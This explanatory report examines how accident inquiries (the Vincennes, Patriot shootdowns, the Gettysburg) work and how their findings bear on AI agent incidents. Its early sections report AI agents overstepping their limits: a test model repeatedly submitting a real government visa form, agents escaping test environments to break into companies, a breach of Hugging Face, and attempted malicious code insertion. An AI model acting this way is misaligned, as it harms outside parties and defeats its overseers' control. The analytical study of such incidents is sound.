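# What investigations of automated-system accidents teach about AI agents

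## What accident inquiries do and how their findings can bear on AI agents

An accident inquiry is an organised investigation of an accident or near miss. A state body, the organisation that operated the equipment, or an outside party may run it. It normally produces an account of what happened, a judgement about why, and advice on preventing a repeat. When the equipment is automated, investigators have to reconstruct both what the machine did and what the people supervising it saw, believed and did at the time.

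Inquiries of this kind followed the downing of an Iranian airliner by the US cruiser Vincennes in 1988, the Patriot missile system's friendly-fire shootdowns in 2003, the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, a fatal collision with an Uber test car in 2018, and several robotaxi incidents since 2023. In 2026 the subject widened to AI agents, which are AI models that pursue a task over many steps by using tools such as a web browser or a command line. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, describes agents that broke out of test environments to infiltrate outside companies, and an attempt to insert malicious code into an open-source project.

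*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a milder example. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form, a visa application, on the State Department's public website and submitted that instead. It did this 20 times in May and August 2026. All the applications were incomplete, and none went through.

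Warship crews, airline pilots and language models have little in common, and a resemblance between two accidents does not prove that they had the same cause. Applying findings from earlier accidents to AI agents therefore requires knowing how inquiries reach their findings and having a rule for deciding which ones also hold for agents.

### What investigators collect and what they issue

Most inquiries rely mainly on recorded data from sources such as flight recorders, radar, vehicle logs and tapes of radio traffic. Investigators also use testimony, design and maintenance documents, and any surviving wreckage. They test components or rerun events in a simulator to try to reconstruct what nobody recorded or saw. An AI agent leaves no wreckage, and its nearest equivalent to a flight recorder is the transcript, which records the agent's reasoning, its actions and the results returned to it.

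Recordings are important because early accounts can be wrong. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, first said the airliner approaching the Vincennes had been diving. The inquiry found it had been climbing, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

In *The Investigative Process*, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes how it investigates accidents in aviation and other transport. Once notified of an accident, the board decides whether to investigate, gathers facts, analyses them, determines a probable cause and issues a report. It then urges others to adopt its recommendations. The phases overlap, and the board tries to finish within 12 to 24 months.

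International aviation rules divide a final report into four parts: factual information, analysis, conclusions and safety recommendations (*ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance*, IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, 2026). This layout helps anyone borrowing from a report, because they can accept the facts and still dispute the analysis.

Inquiries state their conclusions in terms with technical meanings. ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024), the UN aviation agency's rulebook for civil aviation inquiries, defines causes as the actions, omissions, events or conditions that led to the accident. A contributing factor is one whose absence would have made the accident less likely or its consequences less severe. The NTSB's central finding is the probable cause, which is what the board judges to have produced the accident.

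The definition of a contributing factor depends on a counterfactual claim about what would have happened without it. Air investigators can approximate the answer in a simulator, but they cannot repeat the same flight with one thing changed. Investigators can come much closer to that kind of repeat with an AI model.

The International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) wants accident reports to use the term "contributing factors" instead of "causes". Its *Removal of "Causes" in Final Reports of Annex 13 Investigations* (2023) argues that journalists often read only the paragraph under the "causes" heading, and that the public then concludes that a few easily avoided errors explain the accident. It also points out that investigators in Australia, Brazil, New Zealand and several other countries have dropped the older term or never used it. The objection is especially strong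 for automated systems, where the last human mistake is easy to name and the design decisions behind it may have been made years earlier. However, an unranked list of contributing factors gives little help in deciding what to fix first.

Recommendations are not binding, but under Annex 13 a state that receives one must reply within ninety days, saying what action it is taking or why it is taking none.

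### Safety investigations and the other kinds

ICAO first adopted Annex 13 in 1951. Its central rule makes prevention the sole objective of an investigation: "It is not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability." Each state must set up an investigation authority that is independent of its aviation authorities and of anyone else who could interfere. Investigators must have access to all available evidence without delay, and any proceedings about blame must be separate. States must not release witness statements, cockpit voice recordings or draft reports for other purposes unless a designated authority decides that the case for releasing them outweighs the likely harm to future investigations. These records are protected because people who expect their words to be used in court stop talking to investigators.

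Annex 13 also covers serious incidents, which are near misses where an accident was highly probable. ICAO says these differ from accidents "only in the result". The visa applications did no lasting damage, but an investigator following this approach would examine them as if they had.

The NTSB follows the same model. Its procedural rules (NTSB, 2021) let investigators subpoena witnesses and records, enter accident sites and take possession of wreckage. The board alone decides how to test evidence. It handles about 1,200 aviation accidents and incidents a year, partly by drawing on the expertise of manufacturers and operators, which it admits as "parties". According to the NTSB's *The Party System*, parties check the factual reports for accuracy and may propose findings, but they take no part in the analysis. A party that reviews its own procedures because of the accident must give the board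 the results.

American practice is more open about statements to investigators than Annex 13 would suggest. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Participation in Military or Civil Aircraft or Space Safety Investigations* (2019), statements to the NTSB are not privileged, and the relevant portions enter the public record. But courts cannot admit the NTSB's report as evidence.

Armed forces often run two investigations of the same event. After a crash that kills someone, destroys an aircraft or does at least $2.5 million in damage, the US Air Force convenes a safety board, which can promise witnesses confidentiality and has about thirty days to report. Air Combat Command's *Air Force Safety and Mishap Investigations* (2025) explains that the Air Force keeps the confidential testimony and the board's deliberations internal. A separate legal board receives only the factual part of the safety report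 and produces a public report. Witnesses before this second board may have to testify under oath, and their statements can generally be used as evidence against them, so the public report tends to lack the frankest testimony.

Naval administrative investigations explicitly address responsibility and accountability. The Naval Justice School's *JAGMAN Investigations Handbook* (2024) directs the investigating officer to do so, and describes the investigations' main purpose as informing commanders, who then decide what action to take. The senior officials who reviewed the Vincennes inquiry, Fogarty's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), considered whether to censure an officer, and Crowe concluded that no culpable conduct on board had caused the disaster. The NTSB would not have asked whether anyone was culpable. Crowe's conclusion does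 not settle whether the equipment was well designed, just as the absence of blame in an NTSB report does not clear anyone of it.

Criminal investigators try to establish whether someone committed an offence. When a transport accident proves to be a crime, the NTSB hands the lead to local police or the FBI. For AI agents, the law is unsettled. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports a debate over whether existing statutes, including the main US anti-hacking law, make a company liable for break-ins by its agents.

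Much of what the public knows about agent incidents depends on company inquiries. Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies now decide how, when and what to report. The investigations after OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, were voluntary and narrow. GovAI says they produced concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered. California officials said the breach fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the European Union, but EU rules don't require an independent outside investigation.

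Governments have started to respond. In October 2026 a White House task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately, and three federal agencies published practices for handling them. Hoefer notes that these practices are voluntary. Senator Ed Markey had already proposed a federal board to investigate AI-driven hacks (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). A bipartisan bill for a cyber and AI review board followed in November (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

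### How a machine can be involved in harm

A machine can work exactly as its designers intended and still do harm because the design was wrong. For example, an automatic door set to close after ten seconds will close on someone who takes longer to walk through. A machine can also make an error, as when a camera system mistakes a cyclist for a road sign. Or people can misread correct output. The right fix depends on which of these happened, since better sensors will not help a crew that misreads accurate data.

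The Vincennes is the standard example of misreading. Crowe's review, attached to Fogarty's report, found that the ship's Aegis combat system performed as designed and collected accurate data, but a crew member reported that the climbing airliner was descending. Crowe still recommended more work on the displays, including a way to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. If a display makes a fatal misreading easy, the design is partly at fault, and an inquiry that blames only human error is incomplete.

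It is harder to tell a bad design from an error with AI agents. Developers train a model's behaviour instead of writing it out line by line, so there is often no specification precise enough to show that a particular act was "as designed". *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) instead divides the causes of incidents into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. System factors are choices in design and development, such as weak filtering of the text an agent takes in. Contextual factors include the agent's tools and the web pages it reads, some of which may contain text written to hijack its goals. Cognitive errors are failures in understanding information or making decisions. They are the most immediate cause of an incident, but they arise from the other factors, so identifying the agent's mistake does not fully explain the incident, just as identifying a pilot's mistake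 does not fully explain a crash.

### Terms for people, machines and agents

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | The tendency to follow an automated system's output over other evidence, or to miss what it fails to report | A driver follows the navigation screen onto a flooded road that is plainly visible ahead. |
| Automation complacency | A supervisor's declining attention to a system that usually works | After months without a fault, a plant operator stops checking the gauge beside an automatic valve. |
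| Misclassification | Assigning an object, person or system to the wrong category | The Vincennes's crew labelled an airliner an F-14 fighter. |
| Authority | Who or what may start, approve or stop an action | A ship's computer may track an aircraft, but only the captain may order an attack on it. |
| Scope | The targets and methods that an AI agent's task permits | Anthropic's practice form was within scope and the State Department's live site was not. |
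| Alignment | The degree to which an AI system reliably acts as intended, including within the limits it was given | An agent that reports a broken practice form and stops is, in that respect, better aligned than one that files the real form. |
| Chain of thought | The written reasoning a model produces before it acts, which may not reflect everything that drives the action | Before opening a second website, a model writes that the first page failed to load and that it will look for another copy. |

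Scope matters most in security testing. Developers often measure an agent's hacking ability with a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the agent must break into a deliberately vulnerable computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag", to prove it succeeded. Because attacking is the assigned task, an inquiry into such an exercise has to establish which machines the agent had permission to attack, what it had learned about those limits, and whether anything prevented it from reaching other machines.

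### When a finding carries over

A failure mechanism transfers when investigators first found it in an older automated system and it recurs in AI agents. This report uses its own three-part test for transfer, which has no official standing.

The first question is whether the mechanism depends on something AI agents lack. Fatigue is the clearest example. A tired watch officer misses a warning because of how human bodies work, and an agent has no body. If an agent's work got worse over a very long transcript, the resemblance to fatigue would be superficial, and a remedy designed for tired people, such as shorter shifts, would need separate evidence that it works for agents. Fatigue can still affect the people who supervise agents.

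The second question is whether anyone has observed the mechanism in an agent incident, since a mechanism can be possible in an agent without ever having occurred in one. As long as companies choose what to disclose, a lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that it hasn't occurred.

The third question is whether changing the suspected cause changed the behaviour. Investigators can test this by resampling, which means re-running a model from a chosen point in a transcript, often with the evidence edited, and comparing what it does. This directly tests the counterfactual in ICAO's definition of a contributing factor.

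The visa applications show why the third question is needed. The model may have mistaken the live State Department site for another practice copy, or it may have recognized that the site was real and filed the form anyway to complete the task. Both explanations fit the basic facts, and neither depends on anything an agent lacks. Investigators could re-run the model from the moment the practice form failed, with the live site clearly marked as real in only some of the runs. Misclassification would be a more plausible explanation if the marking stopped the submissions, and a much less plausible one if they continued at the same rate.

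The method has weaknesses. A model's output varies from run to run, so a single changed outcome proves little and investigators need to run each version many times. An edit can also change more than intended: a label reading "this site is real" might lead the model to treat the situation as a test. And a result from one model may not hold for its successor. Without such an experiment, a mechanism that an agent could have and that seems to fit a real incident is only a plausible parallel, and the incident's cause remains open.

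## The USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser Vincennes fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The Airbus A300 was on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in southern Iran to Dubai. The ship's crew mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter diving to attack them, but the ship's recordings show that it was climbing steadily inside a civilian air corridor and sending a civilian identification code.

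Rear Admiral William Fogarty held a week of hearings in Bahrain and reported on 28 July. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains his report and reviews of it by two officers senior to him. The department released a censored version in 1988 and later declassified a fuller one. Some of the material censored in 1988 bears directly on the arguments about the case.

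Fogarty's best evidence came from the ship's data tapes, which recorded the radar tracks, the identification signals and most of the operators' button presses. An important gap was that analysts could not recover what the captain and his two principal officers had called up on their own consoles.

### The seven minutes

When the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, the Vincennes had been in a gun battle with Iranian small boats for about four minutes. One group of boats had fired towards the ship's helicopter earlier that morning. Bandar Abbas was a joint military and civilian airfield, and Iran had moved at least one F-14 there eight days before. US commanders had also warned their ships to expect trouble over the Fourth of July weekend. An operator checked the airline timetable when the new contact appeared, but Flight 655 had left 27 minutes late.

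| Time (GMT) | Distance in nautical miles, and recorded altitude | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles, 900 feet | Radar picks up the aircraft. An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy". |
| 06:48 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet | The computer changes the aircraft's track number from 4474 to 4131. |
| 06:49 | 40 miles, 4,000 feet | The Vincennes sends its first radio warning. |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | An operator reports a military signal and a possible F-14. The forward gun jams. |
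| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship tells the task force commander that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away. He agrees, but wants a warning first. |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | Captain Will Rogers holds his fire. |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | A nearby frigate, the Sides, sends another warning. Reports of a descent reach Rogers. |
| 06:54:05 | under 12 miles, above 12,370 feet | Rogers turns the firing key. |
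| 06:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The first missile hits. |

Fogarty estimated that Rogers had about three minutes and forty seconds between hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command and was the first to review the report, thought the real decision took less than a minute.

The two ships sent nine warnings and got no answer. Rogers counted the silence as a sign of hostility, but it was weak evidence, because an innocent airliner could easily have stayed silent. Five of the warnings went out on a military distress frequency, and the task force had told arriving ships in their briefing that commercial aircraft would not answer there. The other four went out on the international distress frequency, but Fogarty concluded that the pilot was probably not listening to it, because he was busy with the climb and with air traffic control.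 The warnings also did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for.

### How a military signal became attached to an airliner

Aegis links a ship's radar, computers and missiles. The radar follows many aircraft at once. The computers give each one a track number, update its position, speed and altitude, and share the information with other ships over a data link. On the Vincennes, four large screens showed senior officers a map of symbols, while each operator could read the details of a selected track on a small text display.

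Aegis did not determine what kind of aircraft it was tracking. Admiral Crowe, whose review followed Crist's, pointed out that nobody had ever advertised it as able to. The radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. People had to judge what the aircraft was, and one of their main clues was identification friend or foe (IFF).

In IFF, a ship transmits a radio query, and a transponder on the aircraft replies with a code in one of several modes. Mode II is military, while civil and military aircraft both use Mode III. Mode IV is encrypted, and Fogarty treated only that mode as conclusive. Flight 655 sent the correct Mode III code, 6760, from take-off until the missile hit. This did not prove that it was a civilian aircraft, because Iranian military aircraft had also used Mode III and had sometimes flown along civilian routes.

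The error began at a separate IFF control box. To query an aircraft, the operator set a "range gate" so that the box accepted replies only from a particular distance. The gate did not follow the aircraft automatically. Fogarty found that the identification supervisor selected Flight 655 as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The airliner moved towards the ship, but the gate stayed near the airfield. Radio signals were travelling unusually far that day because of atmospheric conditions, so a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas could have answered the query. The supervisor saw a Mode II reply with code 1100, which US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s, and announced a possible F-14.

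Nobody identified the aircraft that sent the signal. The main computer, which matched IFF replies to tracks, never held a Mode II reply for Flight 655. Another operator, the tactical information coordinator, queried the airliner again after the announcement and got only Mode III. But the F-14 identification was already spreading. A crew member tagged the contact "F-14" on the large screen, and the ship reported an F-14 to the task force commander. Several people also thought they had heard an F-14 warning from the ship's signals intelligence room. Fogarty believed the room probably had given one, but its staff denied it. The crew now thought two sources had identified the contact as an F-14.

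Misclassification recurs in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and, in a different form, among AI agents that took real computers for simulated ones.

Crowe did not think the false signal was critical. Without it, he argued, the contact would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. If that is right, a better range gate would not have saved the airliner, and the standing instruction to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy" was the greater danger. Crist ordered a correction to that instruction. But Crowe's argument probably understates the effect of the F-14 identification. The task force commander gave it as one of his reasons for agreeing to the engagement, and he had no live data of his own to check it against.

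### Climbing on the tapes, descending in the reports

The tapes leave little doubt that the airliner was climbing. The ship's radar and the airliner's transponder both gave a steadily rising altitude, and witnesses aboard the Sides also remembered a climb. Yet the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer calling out the contact's details on an internal voice circuit, reported that it was descending. Crist wrote that the figures on the petty officer's own display would have shown it climbing.

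The officers disagreed about how long the false altitude reports went on. Fogarty found that the altitudes reaching Rogers were correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away, at 06:53:45. Crowe put the interval between the first false report and the decision at 20 to 30 seconds. Crist described Rogers's air-warfare adviser telling him of a rapid descent during the final minute and forty seconds. Some crew members remembered the altitude starting to fall when the aircraft was 20 to 25 miles away, which would have been a minute or more before the firing.

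Fogarty offered two simple explanations for the coordinator's reports of a descent. The coordinator might have called out only distances, which were falling, and listeners took them for altitudes. Or he misread his display and swapped the two figures. Several people remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, and Fogarty traced one such recollection to a point 33 seconds after the missile hit, when the broken aircraft was falling through that height. So at least some of the testimony about a descent may have been an honest memory of what happened after the hit. That cannot explain what the coordinator reported before the launch, and Crowe called the misreading the most puzzling mistake in the case. Three other crew members supported the coordinator, but Crowe was not sure they had reached their view independently.

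The officers disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. Crist thought the last one "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it was probably not decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. Fogarty's view was closer to Crist's. He wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the information in his computer system.

### Stress, task fixation and scenario fulfilment

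Fogarty asked the Navy for medical advice after discovering how far the testimony differed from the tapes. A psychiatrist and a physiologist arrived after the hearings had closed. Drawing heavily on their analysis, he concluded that stress, task fixation and unconscious distortion of data "may have played a major role".

The crew was under a lot of stress. The forward gun had jammed, so the ship made a full-rudder turn at 30 knots to aim the other gun, and books and loose equipment fell from the desks in the combat information centre, the room from which the crew ran the battle. Task fixation means concentrating so hard on one job that others go unnoticed. Fogarty did not say who was fixated, but Rogers may have been. He kept his screen and cursor on the small boats, which he considered the most immediate danger, and relied on spoken reports about the aircraft.

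The medical advisers called this distortion of data scenario fulfilment, in which people interpret new evidence to fit the situation they already expect. In Fogarty's account, the Mode II report convinced the coordinator that he was watching an F-14, and he then unconsciously altered the incoming information to match an attack. Much of the other evidence could also be read that way. The ship detected no radar emissions from a fighter, but an F-14 can fly with its radar off. The airliner was between 3 and 4 miles from the centre of a corridor that extended 10 miles on either side, and Rogers took this as unusual for a commercial flight. Once the crew expected an attack, the aircraft could have done very little to change their minds. Rogers did keep some doubt, though, and according to Crist he held his fire at 20 miles because of the missing radar emissions.

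The organisation of the watch made a mistake harder to catch. Rogers had moved his most trusted air-warfare officer to a seat beside him. The job of checking the coordinator's reports then fell to a less experienced man who had not completed his formal qualification for it. The coordinator thought him weak and began to act as the leader himself. The trusted officer, who was also the ship's main voice on the radio to headquarters, passed on the reports of a descent without looking at the altitude on his own console. He later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people".

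That remark makes the Vincennes a poor example of automation bias. The computer had the right altitude, and the officers believed their colleagues instead.

Scenario fulfilment is a reasonable explanation of the coordinator's behaviour, but it was diagnosed afterwards and has not been tested. Fogarty's explanation, that somebody confused distance with altitude, needs no psychological theory. The two could both be true, since a crew expecting an attack would be less likely to question a falling number.

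The large screens that Rogers and his senior officers were watching could not show altitude in real time. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing, they had to compare successive numbers on a small text display. Fogarty recommended adding an option to show altitude on the large screens and making the range gate follow the selected aircraft. Crowe wanted the screens to separate crucial information from the rest, so that commanders would not have to shift their attention between displays.

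Operators also struggled with the controls. In the last two minutes the missile supervisor pressed a button more than twenty times to request a guidance radar, while the officer who had to authorise it kept pressing the wrong buttons and getting a message to select a weapon. He found the right one three seconds after Rogers turned the key. The Department of Defense cut most of this sequence from the 1988 public version.

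### What the reviewing officers changed

Fogarty recommended that nobody face disciplinary or administrative action. Crist rejected this and censured one officer, whose name the department blanked out. Crowe, who saw no culpable conduct, advised withdrawing the censure. He argued that a letter meant as private guidance could hardly serve that purpose amid so much publicity. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci agreed and had the letter withdrawn.

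Crist also rejected two of Fogarty's safety proposals. One was to tell Iran directly that US ships would presume an aircraft harmless only if it crossed the Gulf above 25,000 feet. Crist preferred to raise the matter through ICAO. The other was to reword the radio warnings. Crist thought this unnecessary because the task force had already revised them. He approved the proposed study of combat stress and suggested adding measures of human performance to the Navy's battle simulations.

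Crowe mainly changed the allocation of blame. Fogarty had written that Iran "must share the responsibility" for letting an airliner fly towards a battle. Crowe went further, calling Iran's actions the proximate cause and assigning it the principal responsibility. That judgement was about who started the fighting, and it doesn't help explain why the crew thought a climbing aircraft was diving.

### Did the crew look up the wrong aircraft?

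Later analysts have proposed another source for the false descent. It depends on how the ships numbered their tracks.

The Vincennes's computer first gave Flight 655 the track number 4474. The Sides, about 18 miles away, reported the same aircraft over the data link as 4131. The Vincennes's computer matched the two tracks to one aircraft, adopted 4131 and dropped 4474. About three minutes later HMS Manchester, a British warship, joined the link and transmitted 4474 as the track number of a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away over the Gulf of Oman.

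According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, Rogers then asked for an update on 4474, and his crew told him it was descending at 450 knots. This was true of the other aircraft, an American jet descending to its carrier, but Rogers thought they meant the contact approaching his ship. *The Vicennes incident*, which uses the inquiry's unclassified data, treats a mix-up of this kind as one possible explanation.

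Only part of the theory rests on the official report. Fogarty's timeline includes the change of number and the reuse of the old one. It also includes a suggestive detail. At 06:52 an operator on the Vincennes selected track 4474 for five seconds, when it was 110 miles away at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. The timeline does not include Rogers's question or the answer to it. Fogarty also concluded that no track crossover had occurred, because the link had never assigned the number 4131 to two aircraft at once. That finding does not rule out a person using an out-of-date number, which can happen even when the link is working perfectly.

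The recorded speeds favour the theory. Crew members remembered the contact flying at 445 or 450 knots, and the ship's report after the shootdown also gave 445. The tapes never show Flight 655 flying faster than 385 knots during the approach. Looking up the American jet would produce that error, but confusing distance with altitude would not.

The timing fits the theory less well. The Vincennes's system dropped track 4474 forty seconds after the operator selected it, so by about 06:53:45 at the latest. According to Fogarty, the false altitude reports began at that time. Anyone who entered the old number after that should have found nothing. The timing fits better if the descent reports began earlier, as some of the crew remembered. The question will probably stay open because the tapes did not capture what Rogers and his adviser selected on their consoles.

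### Objections to the official account

The Vincennes was inside Iranian territorial waters for part of the battle. Fogarty recorded this, but the Department of Defense removed the finding from the version it published in 1988. That omission lends some support to John Barry and Roger Charles, who charged in Newsweek's "Sea of Lies" (1992) that the official account was misleading. The public version kept a radio warning in which the crew said the ship was operating in international waters. The full report does not say when the ship entered Iranian waters, so it does not establish whether the warning was false when the crew sent it.

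Officials argued that the ship had the right to be in territorial waters. The rules of engagement allowed a vessel under attack to pursue its attackers there for as long as they posed an imminent threat, and Fogarty found that Rogers had applied the rules correctly. Rogers testified that he had been ready to break off until the boats turned towards his ships. This defence answers the complaint that the Vincennes broke its rules, but it does not explain why the public could not know where the ship had been, or settle whether a cruiser should have closed with small boats at high speed.

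David Carlson, the commander of the Sides, thought that track 4131 was not behaving like a combat aircraft, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes case study*. In the Naval History and Heritage Command's account, he noted the steady climb and the absence of fighter radar signals and concluded that it was an airliner. He did not pass this on because he assumed that the Vincennes, with its Aegis radar, had better information than he had.

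Fogarty's version of Carlson's judgement is weaker. In it, Carlson evaluated the contact as "a non-threat", partly because of an F-14's capabilities against ships, and then turned his attention elsewhere. He could have reached that view without deciding that the aircraft was civilian. However, two others on the Sides did identify it as a civilian flight, and they remembered telling a senior watch officer, who did not recall hearing it. On the Vincennes, too, one officer stood up and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him, and the engagement continued.

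Crowe replied that the sensors gave no clear sign that the contact was not an F-14, and that a captain with so little time has to trust his team. The aircraft was also heading for the Vincennes but not directly for the Sides, which was not in the gun battle. Still, people on both ships considered that the aircraft might be an airliner before the Vincennes fired. That weakens Crowe's claim that Rogers had no other prudent course, because Rogers had been given tactical command of the Sides at 06:51, and asking its crew what they saw would have taken only seconds.

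### The Gettysburg, 2024

Thirty-six years later, in December 2024, another Aegis cruiser made a similar mistake. The USS Gettysburg was in the Red Sea with the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman when it fired at two American F/A-18 fighters, shooting one down and narrowly missing the other. The pilot of the downed jet ejected. Business Insider, which reviewed the investigation, reported that the crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship missiles fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni armed group, and had also targeted a third friendly aircraft without firing. The Navy released its findings on 4 December 2025, together with those on three other accidents from the same deployment, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025).

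Identification equipment was again involved, this time because it was faulty. A new watch took over in the combat information centre while the fighters were returning to the carrier, and The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know the IFF system was malfunctioning. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* describes a watch team unsure which identification functions were working, and fault reports that did not give decision-makers a clear picture. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage shortly before so that a helicopter could land.

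On the Vincennes, the equipment had worked and people had overruled it. The Gettysburg's crew relied on displays that were less accurate than they assumed, which is much closer to automation bias. The remedies therefore differ. A clearer altitude display might have helped Rogers, whereas the Gettysburg's watch needed to know that its displays were missing information.

The two inquiries also judged training differently. Fogarty considered the Vincennes adequately trained, although it had missed two exercises designed for the Gulf because it deployed early. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) says the 152-page Gettysburg investigation found a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. Janes quotes the Navy as naming a lack of integrated training among the causes, and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes some of the problems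 as systemic.

According to Air Force Times, commanders saw the danger in the Gettysburg's engagement too late for "Bittersweet", the Navy's code word for possible friendly fire, to stop it. After the Vincennes incident, Crowe had recommended that a senior air-warfare officer confirm any important report that arrived just as the captain was about to fire. Such a check depends on someone having accurate information and a few seconds to speak.

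The Navy called the Gettysburg shootdown preventable, and TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* quotes the Navy as saying it had taken "appropriate accountability actions". In 1988, Fogarty described Rogers's decision as prudent, and the only censure that resulted from his inquiry lasted about two weeks.

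## The Patriot friendly-fire shootdowns, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado bomber on 22 March and a US Navy F/A-18 fighter on 2 April, killing three airmen. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot fired a missile at a Patriot radar. The Patriot crews were acting on tracks that the computer had wrongly labelled as missiles, whereas the Vincennes's crew had misread accurate data. Investigators therefore had to explain both why the computer made the mistake and why nobody caught it.

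### How a Patriot battery works

A Patriot battery has a radar, several missile launchers and a control van with a crew of two. The radar tracks objects in the sky, and the computer classifies each one, for example as an aircraft, a tactical ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions and so threatens the battery itself. The computer uses the object's flight path and other features, including whether it answers an identification friend or foe (IFF) query. The crew then adds any outside information, applies the rules of engagement and decides whether to fire. A battalion command centre coordinates several batteries, and an Air Force authority above it grants permission to engage.

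Patriot has two operating modes, described in *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, a US Army Research Laboratory psychologist with more than 35 years of work on Army air defence. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. An operator who hesitates therefore prevents a launch in semi-automatic mode but permits one in automatic mode. The crew can abort a missile in flight in either mode.

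Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, in airspace full of friendly aircraft. Its automatic mode gives operators few chances to influence an engagement once it has begun. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use that mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage each step, and in the 1991 Gulf War crews switched to automatic to engage Iraqi Scuds. Hawley recalls anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in that war. In a 1992 paper, he warned against relying on the automatic mode, but he says he could not persuade the Army.

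In 2003 the coalition deployed up to 62 Patriot batteries, 40 of them American, to stop ballistic missiles. The batteries had no assigned role against aircraft but could fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense.

### The Tornado, 22 March

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. It had just begun its descent and was at about 18,000 feet when the Patriot missile struck, killing the pilot and navigator instantly. The Patriot crew's display had shown an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query, got no reply and fired.

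A Royal Air Force Board of Inquiry examined the flight recorder, the wreckage and statements from British and American witnesses. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Board's findings, including eight contributory factors.

| Layer | What the British board found |
|---|---|
| Machine classification | The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered many types from around the world, and the descending Tornado met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on Iraq's known weapons. |
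| Identification | The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure, that the crew did not know about. The battery could read encrypted Mode 4 replies, but it did not have the codes for Mode 1, a simpler signal that all coalition aircraft used. |
| Communications | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and did not have the wider picture of the airspace. |
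| Crew action | The crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Their training had taught them to engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on recognising false alarms. |
| Orders and procedures | The rules of engagement did not protect a friendly aircraft that the computer had classified as a missile. Planners had not considered the Patriots' positions when they set the return route, and aircrew had misleading instructions about flying without IFF. |

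US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the failure of the Tornado's IFF transponder, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Central Command also found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent. The British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

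The British board agreed that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the shootdown. But the transponder failure doesn't fully explain it, because the Patriot's software counted a missing reply as evidence of a missile. A missing reply cannot show that an aircraft is hostile, since transponders on friendly aircraft sometimes fail. The Vincennes's captain had similarly taken the airliner's radio silence as evidence that it was hostile.

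The fault may also have been present for the whole flight. Ground crew tested the Tornado's Mode 4 before engine start and it worked, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. A British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft did not report the Tornado or log a fault. There were procedures for returning with a broken IFF, but a crew that believed its IFF was working had no reason to follow them. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended checking every aircraft's IFF after take-off and fitting a cockpit warning that covered every type of failure.

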